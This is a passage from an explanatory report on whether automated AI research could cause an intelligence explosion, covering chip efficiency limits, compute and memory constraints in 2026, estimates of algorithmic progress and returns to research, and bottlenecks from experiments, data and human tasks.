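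Transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Estimates of the smallest workable gate, the part that switches a transistor on and off, range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres, and silicon's pattern of atoms repeats every half a nanometre. Progress may stall well before gates get that small. In its 2022 roadmap, the chip industry expected the spacing between gates to fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank in proportion, about 1.6 times as many transistors would fit on a chip.

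Wires have not improved along with transistors. A wire uses energy each time its voltage changes, and the energy per centimetre at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007. Thinner wires use slightly less energy, but their higher resistance slows the signal. Chips now contain kilometres of wire, which probably uses more energy than the transistors.

Engineers could also lower the voltage, since the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. But at low voltages, transistors switch more slowly and leak current when they should be off. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that estimates a practical minimum of 0.5 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Lowering the voltage that far would only halve the energy.

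Designers have therefore turned to other improvements, such as lower precision. A simple multiplier combines every binary digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its energy use grows with the square of the number of digits. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the energy to about a sixteenth, and neural networks still work surprisingly well despite the rounding errors. But a 4-bit number can be halved in length only twice more. New number formats have also taken three to four years to become common, according to Epoch AI.

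Specialised designs save energy by sharing one set of control circuits among many arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has at least 49,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do at once, while a bare multiplier might need about 4,800. Removing all the overhead would therefore bring perhaps a tenfold gain. But the chip could then do little except multiply, so it would be a bad investment if AI methods changed.

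Moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from ordinary memory uses more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Advanced packaging reduces the energy needed to move data by mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin piece of silicon, which connects them with many short wires.

Counting only arithmetic can understate progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* uses an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. It shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. This capacity matters for self-improvement because an automated research workforce would consist of such agents.

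### The efficiency limit of CMOS chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule it could ever perform. They found that leakage should be negligible in a well-designed chip, which leaves two main costs, switching transistors and charging wires. The energy per operation is roughly

*E* = *nQ* + *nCLV*²

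where *n* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* is the energy per switch, *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it needs per volt), *L* is the length of wire charged per switch, and *V* is the voltage. They estimated how low each could go:

| Quantity | Plausible range at the limit |
|---|---|
| *n* | 30 to 3,000 |
| *Q* | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| *C* | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
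| *L* | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for *Q* starts from the Landauer limit and adds a margin for reliability. The range for *n* is based on a very simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which are assumed to switch in each operation. The upper end of the range for *n* allows for control circuits.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each combination. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so CMOS chips could become about 207 times more efficient. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which puts the possible improvement between roughly 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

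The energy efficiency of graphics chips such as the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings, would take 21 years. Counting from 2023, chips would reach the limit in about 2044, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 2037 to 2050. These dates assume progress continues at its past rate. If AI made chip research and production ten times faster, the same improvement would take about two years.

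The limit applies only to conventional CMOS chips, because Ho and colleagues excluded reversible circuits, optical connections, analogue computing and chips that calculate inside their memory. Any of these might exceed the limit, but none has yet replaced conventional CMOS chips for training large AI systems.

Energy is still a small part of the cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about 30,000 dollars, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about 3,000. Even if chips became free, the total would fall only 11-fold unless they also became more efficient. Free chips that were also 207 times as efficient would make computing about 2,300 times cheaper at constant electricity prices. After that, only cheaper energy or a different technology could reduce the cost further.

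### Constraints in 2026

Developers can also increase their computing power by building more data centres, but supply already limits them. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because its chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. The company expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

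AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI started at 30 gigawatts and doubled its use every year, it would need all of the world's current output in about seven years. The electricity supply therefore can't support the current growth for decades, but growth could continue for several more years if utilities can build plants and power lines quickly enough.

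High-bandwidth memory is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became scarce after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. All three major memory suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean supplier SK Hynix. Epoch estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025.

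AI had more room to expand its use of processor manufacturing. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. But if AI's use of these wafers grew by 70 per cent a year, in line with spending, and total production stayed the same, AI would use all of them in about four years. Production is also fragile because, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips.

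Money may be the hardest constraint to overcome. Capital spending on AI is approaching one trillion dollars a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can borrow to cover the difference, but lenders will eventually want evidence that AI earns enough to repay them.

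### Whether growth must slow

The leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while because they use only part of that total. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the total.

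Epoch calculates that quadrupling compute each year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, or around a seventh of today's world output. Spending that much would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Longer training runs will also stop helping. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that, a developer would usually do better to start later with better chips and algorithms than to train for longer.

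Slower growth in compute could also slow software progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modelled this effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves as developers use more compute for experiments. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, just as technology grew λ/β times as fast as the workforce in Jones's equation. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the horizon's growth rate.

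They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI had to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest systems. They do not consider this evidence decisive.

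The forecast can't be used as evidence against a software-driven explosion, because the model rules one out by assumption. It assumes that experiments depend only on compute, so a million extra AI researchers would make no difference. Its other assumption, a steady trend in time horizons, has also become doubtful. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Epoch's training-compute trend shows no similar acceleration, though data on recent private models are sparse. Over short periods, then, AI progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. Researchers at METR list compute among several possible bottlenecks on accelerating progress, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

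There is also a good case that hardware growth can continue for some years. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the likely bottlenecks up to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each one. Growth in new chip capacity slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year afterwards, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown since 2024.

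Compute would keep growing even if spending on AI chips stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, and spending then stays constant while chips keep getting 49 per cent better per dollar each year. If no chips wear out, the stock would still double in the next year and grow almost sixfold in three years. Growth would nevertheless slow severely, since at its previous pace the stock would have grown 27-fold in those three years.

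### How AI could speed up its own hardware

AI can contribute to hardware growth by helping to design better chips or produce more of them. Companies already use AI in chip design. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also advance robotics enough to automate chip production.

Both feedback loops are slow because they produce physical objects. After engineers finish a design, a factory needs months to make the chips, which other companies must then package, test and install. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said that installation alone took about three months, though it later reduced this to weeks. Even if AI made design instant, most of the other delays would remain.

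Once a better design is in full production, however, it can spread quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. A design that doubled performance could account for most of that capacity within about a year. Better designs will eventually reach the CMOS limit, unless AI also helps engineers develop a different technology.

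Expanding production takes longer. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a chip factory usually takes longer and depends on extremely specialised machines. Robots could speed up construction, but they would have to be built first. But this loop could continue after chips stopped improving, because more factories can make more chips of the same design. Its limits are energy, materials and the time each factory needs to help produce the next.

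The hardware loops are therefore unlikely to start an explosion that takes only months. They could still strengthen one that began in software, or keep progress going for years after software gains became harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model by Tom Davidson and others in which automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

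### How many researchers today's chips could run

An explosion in software could happen without new hardware if existing chips could already run a huge research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate from token counts that OpenAI could run about twenty million AI researchers. They conclude more cautiously that one developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

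The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's. It also takes its token count for a day's research from an average over benchmark runs, whether or not the results matched an expert's work. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all of this capacity for research. Even if these assumptions make the estimate a thousand times too high, the company could still run 20,000 AI researchers, several times the number of people it would need to match.

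Estimates of the brain's computing power provide a rough check that does not depend on tokens. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is also Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, so the hardware could match about 1.7 million brains. Running around the clock, it could do about five million eight-hour days of work every day. This is within Chan and colleagues' range of two million to two hundred million, but it assumes software as efficient as the brain's, which nobody has yet written. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the hardware would do only about 50,000 eight-hour days of work every day.

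More hardware would enlarge this workforce of AI researchers even without better software. Epoch finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, with Anthropic spending nearly ten billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. A company that tripled its compute could run three times as many AI researchers of the same kind.

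## Returns to research on AI software

Better software would enlarge this workforce without any new chips. How much the workforce could grow this way depends on how much research each further improvement takes, and the best evidence on that comes from past gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure software progress by comparing how much compute old and new algorithms need to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image recognition systems and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

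Retraining every important language model would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared existing test results instead. They used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. They assumed that

loss = a/N^x + b/D^y

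where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To allow for better algorithms, they let *N* and *D* each count for a fixed percentage more with every year of publication. A 2020 model then performs like a slightly larger 2019 model trained on slightly more text. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the two percentages together give the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

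They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, which later writers usually round to threefold. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to growth of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The estimate also includes gains from better training data, because the method can't separate them from gains in the algorithms.

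This trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years. Ho and colleagues advise caution about that number because their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also found that larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, more than better algorithms did.

### Why later estimates differ

Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates that include these later stages. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in their forecast of time horizons, put the growth at 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho put it at tenfold in 2026. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year.

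| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | Pretraining to one fixed target | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All stages | 3.5× |
| Doubling time used by Chan and colleagues | Training, software improvements only | 6.3× |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All stages | 10× |

The GPT-2 figure comes from the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss. This target is fixed, but GPT-2 could do very little compared with current systems, and its loss measures only how well it predicts text. A method that teaches a model to reason could make it far more useful without improving its loss. Estimates that cover every stage of training include such gains, but they depend on guesses about compute because companies have published little since 2024 about how they trained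 their models.

Measured progress also depends on the task. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. Cheaper hardware explains some of this, but much of it comes from software. Because progress is so uneven, threefold a year is best treated as a rough estimate for pretraining and a conservative one for AI software as a whole.

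### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates express progress as a single multiplier, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training their own models.

They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements partly do the same job. Even with generous allowances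 for better data and other changes they did not test, the total came to about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year since 2012. The 22,000-fold gain is almost 300 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

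A second gain also grew with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind found that training data should grow as fast as model size. At 2023 scale, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements, which help equally at every scale, reduce it by a factor of only 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

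The apparent rate of progress can therefore depend on which older algorithm a researcher uses for comparison. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of modern transformer with more and more compute. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer, since nobody has invented anything new.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million adjustable values, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more, so the factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 7, even at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they did not study reasoning methods or anything introduced after 2023. But they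 observed their main result, that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, within the range they tested, so it does not depend on the extrapolation.

### Whether software can advance without more compute

Software improvements alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion if better algorithms raise capability only when compute also grows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models. In the first, capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, *A* × *T*, so it can rise as long as efficiency does, even with compute fixed. In the second, capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect unless *T* also increases.

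The second model is deliberately extreme. A developer whose compute stopped growing would keep its existing gains and still work at the largest scale anyone had reached. It would lose only the further savings that existing algorithms bring as compute grows.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do. An AI system trying to improve itself on fixed hardware would have the same reason.

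The history of GPT-2 supports this suggestion. Researchers have matched its performance with less and less compute, so they must have found many improvements that do not require large training runs. However, GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP to train, far more than the smallest runs Gundlach and colleagues studied. The researchers also had a growing supply of chips for their experiments. The 700-fold gain therefore shows that algorithms can improve a great deal at a modest scale, but does not show that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have found the same improvements.

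### Estimating the returns to research

To estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, economists need to measure both that effort and its results. When both have grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of roughly 1 because they take both efficiency and effort, including the chips used for experiments, to have tripled every year.

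*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys this simple ratio and three more elaborate statistical methods. Two of the methods allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network. But better statistics can't make up for poor data on research effort. An economist studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best ones, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the first number often grows much faster and so gives a lower *r*. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

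Forethought quotes Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for four kinds of software: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under given constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Only image recognition involves training a neural network in much the same way as a language model, so the other three estimates are weaker evidence about AI.

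Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reviewed the evidence and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson considered values of *r* between 0.5 and 2 reasonable after allowing for the compute that experiments need. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They raised their estimate because software research produces new capabilities as well as more efficient versions of existing systems, and lowered it for limits such as scarce compute. Forethought gives about even odds that progress in software alone would accelerate after full automation.

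In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill looked at AI research more directly, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in a field. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

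Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. It treats a student's first paper like the work of a large industrial team, and it misses researchers at companies that no longer publish. If the number of these uncounted researchers grew faster than the number of authors, the estimates of *r* are too high. Progress in a field can also come from people outside it, such as engineers who write the software its researchers use.

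### How much of the progress came from compute

The greatest weakness of these estimates is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. An economist who compares progress only with the number of researchers attributes all of it to them, including any that came from the added chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

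If growth in compute was responsible for half of the measured progress in software, the value of *r* for researchers alone would be half as large. Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates would fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Even if compute was responsible for only a fifth of the progress, the lowest estimate would fall to 0.96.

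Nobody knows how much of the progress in AI software is due to growth in compute rather than research. The share may be large, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured gain from the transformer grew with every increase in training compute, without any further research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the contributions of researchers and chips at four AI companies, but their results depend heavily on what they assume about experiments.

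Other errors could make the estimates too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of *r* leave out later stages of training and better tools for AI systems, which have brought large gains recently. Counting researchers also misses improvements in their quality, which could matter because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one brilliant one.

Existing estimates for AI also measure only training efficiency. The returns to research on running efficiency, which sets the size of the AI workforce, may be higher or lower.

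Ho and Whitfill think that existing data can't resolve the dispute and that researchers should run experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but cheaper if AI systems did the work. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both would be cheaper still. Until somebody collects such evidence, an *r* above 1 is plausible but far from established.

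### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right and AI systems did all the research. They average the results for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 for the effect of extra researchers and β = 1.01 for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The difference is 0.39, and the calculation then has four steps:

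1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
2. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.
4. Nine doublings, rounded up from 8.5, take a total of about 17 months.

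AI progress would therefore become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if *r* stayed at this level and no other obstacles arose. Chan and colleagues present this as a conditional result, not a forecast.

The value of λ is a reason for caution because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect duplicated work to keep the increase below twofold. Researchers might become more productive in larger groups, but a value this high could also mean that some of the progress attributed to them came from growth in compute.

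The result is sensitive to such changes. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but progress would take 32 months to become ten times faster. Starting from the slower doubling time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues found would have a similar effect, and with both changes it would take five years. If only λ were halved, because half the gains were due to compute, *r* would be about 0.7 and progress would slow down.

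The equation may also fail at such speeds. Economists have tested it mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, with research workforces that grow slowly. Millions of AI researchers working on a single problem would be far outside those conditions.

### How far software could improve

Even a high *r* would bring little acceleration if algorithms were already close to the best possible. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assumed that efficiency could still rise by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, a gain of between a millionfold and ten thousand trillionfold. They used a range because nobody knows where the limit is, and ran their model many times with values drawn at random.

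Davidson and Houlden describe this as 6 to 16 years of progress, because the effective compute used in AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year. That pace includes growth in chips as well as better algorithms. If software efficiency alone tripled every year, the same gains would take about 13 to 34 years.

The human brain provides a rough check on the lower figure. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, the largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much computation as a brain does in thirty years. A 500-fold gain would make AI about as efficient at learning as a person. A millionfold gain would let AI learn the same things with about 1/2,000 of the computation a brain uses. Nothing rules this out, but no known learner is close to that efficient. There would be more room for improvement if the first system able to do all of the research required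 a much larger training run. The higher figure of 16 orders of magnitude has much less support.

A tenfold acceleration might need far less room for improvement than that. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, it takes 8.5 doublings, a gain of about 360-fold. But in the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the same speed-up took a 100,000-fold gain. That is still below a millionfold, but *r* would probably start to fall before algorithms reached their limit, as the remaining improvements became harder to find.

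Some parts of the software will reach their limits much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already achieve half of the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double their speed. Large gains would have to come from parts with more room to improve, such as the way a system learns.

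## Experiments, data, human tasks and time as bottlenecks

The threshold of *r* = 1 applies when AI systems do all the research and nothing else holds them back. In practice, AI research also needs chips for experiments, data and time for training runs to finish, and people may have to keep doing some of the work. Any input that can't grow along with the AI workforce may limit how fast research progresses.

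Suppose a research project takes 100 days, one step after another, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the steps instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. If AI can do 99 days' worth instantly, one day remains and the speed-up is a hundredfold. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

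1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

If 90 per cent of a project's work goes 10 times as fast (*f* = 0.9, *S* = 10), the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science as a whole. If AI made 40 per cent of scientific work 90 times faster, science would speed up by only about 65 per cent.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same steps in the same proportions, even when some become much easier. But a research group with plenty of one input can often use more of it and less of another. For example, if AI can easily test a thousand ideas, people can spend less time judging in advance which idea is best. The economist Benjamin Jones accounts for this substitution in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where the effect of AI on a field depends on the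 share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strong a bottleneck is. If σ is 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without more eggs. If σ is between 0 and 1, the scarce input still sets a limit, but a higher one. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

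Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the limit that human tasks set when AI labour is unlimited. Research effort can then be at most 1/(1 − *f*)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could do alone:

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

The σ = 0 column gives the same tenfold and hundredfold limits as the simple calculation. The other columns show that the tightness of a bottleneck depends on both σ and the share of work that is automated.

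### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new training method by training models with it, which takes chips. If AI multiplied the research workforce while the number of chips stayed fixed, the new workers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

How much a fixed stock of chips limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, multiplying the number of researchers by a million would multiply research effort by about 250,000 if σ were 2, by 1,000 if σ were 1, and by 2 if σ were 0.5. If σ were 0, the extra researchers would add nothing.

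Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute can replace labour, companies should have used much more compute per employee as a result. For instance, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2.58 would use about six times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ of 0 would use the same amount as before.

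They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and chip prices from rental rates. They then analysed the data with two models:

| Model | What researchers combine with their labour | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Total research compute | 2.58 |
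| Frontier experiments | Research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's leading models | −0.10 |

In the compute model, a given amount of computing is equally useful whatever the size of the company's best models. Its σ of 2.58 means labour can easily replace compute, so a chip shortage need not prevent a software-driven explosion.

The frontier-experiments model assumes that when a company's best model takes ten times as much compute to train, a useful experiment also takes ten times as much. On this assumption, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in this theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

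With any σ below 1, Whitfill and Wu's equations allow explosive growth on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce explosive growth too. A low σ would still allow a burst of progress. In the standard formula with σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double if compute has half the weight, but it can grow up to tenfold if compute has a tenth of the weight.

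The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the frontier-experiments model, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, which would mean that experiments used about nine times as much compute as those runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

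The compute model has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of compute differently. The frontier-experiments model gives values near or below zero in all the same checks.

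Randomised trials inside AI companies, which Whitfill and Wu plan to run, could provide better evidence. If σ is near 0, doubling only a team's labour or only its compute should achieve little. To choose between the two models, the trials would also have to vary the size of the AI model each team was trying to improve. If teams working on larger AI models needed proportionally more compute to make the same progress, the frontier-experiments model would be right.

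Small experiments may be able to replace large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small training runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. The gain occurs only once if this ratio stays the same, but researchers might keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a small test could have led researchers to underestimate it badly.

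### Data and checkable work

Language models have learned mainly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Developers can avoid this problem where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a programming problem, and three pass the tests. The developers train the model to make attempts like those three more likely. Next time perhaps ten will pass, and when the problem becomes easy, the developers choose a harder one. A similar method works in mathematics if a program can check each step of a proof. The model generates its own training data, and nobody has to know the solution beforehand.

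This method needs a check that is quick, inexpensive and hard to fool. If a test takes one second, a single computer can check 86,400 programs a day. But a new drug may need years of trials in patients, and the results are noisy because patients differ. For a business strategy or a novel, people may not even agree on what counts as success. A system trained on tasks that are easy to check may still learn general skills that help in these fields.

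AI research is less limited by a shortage of data than most fields, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a program faster or a model more accurate. An AI system can time a faster version of a small program in seconds, but testing a new model design may require a long training run. In that case, developers avoid the shortage of data only by using more compute.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers may not be able to repeat some of these gains, since they can remove bad text from a collection only once. But AI systems could help create new training tasks, and Ho and colleagues' work on language models suggests that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, a shortage of data would become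 less serious as algorithms improved.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI might get better at AI research without getting much better at other things, because some work is much easier to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are needed for the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy changed little.

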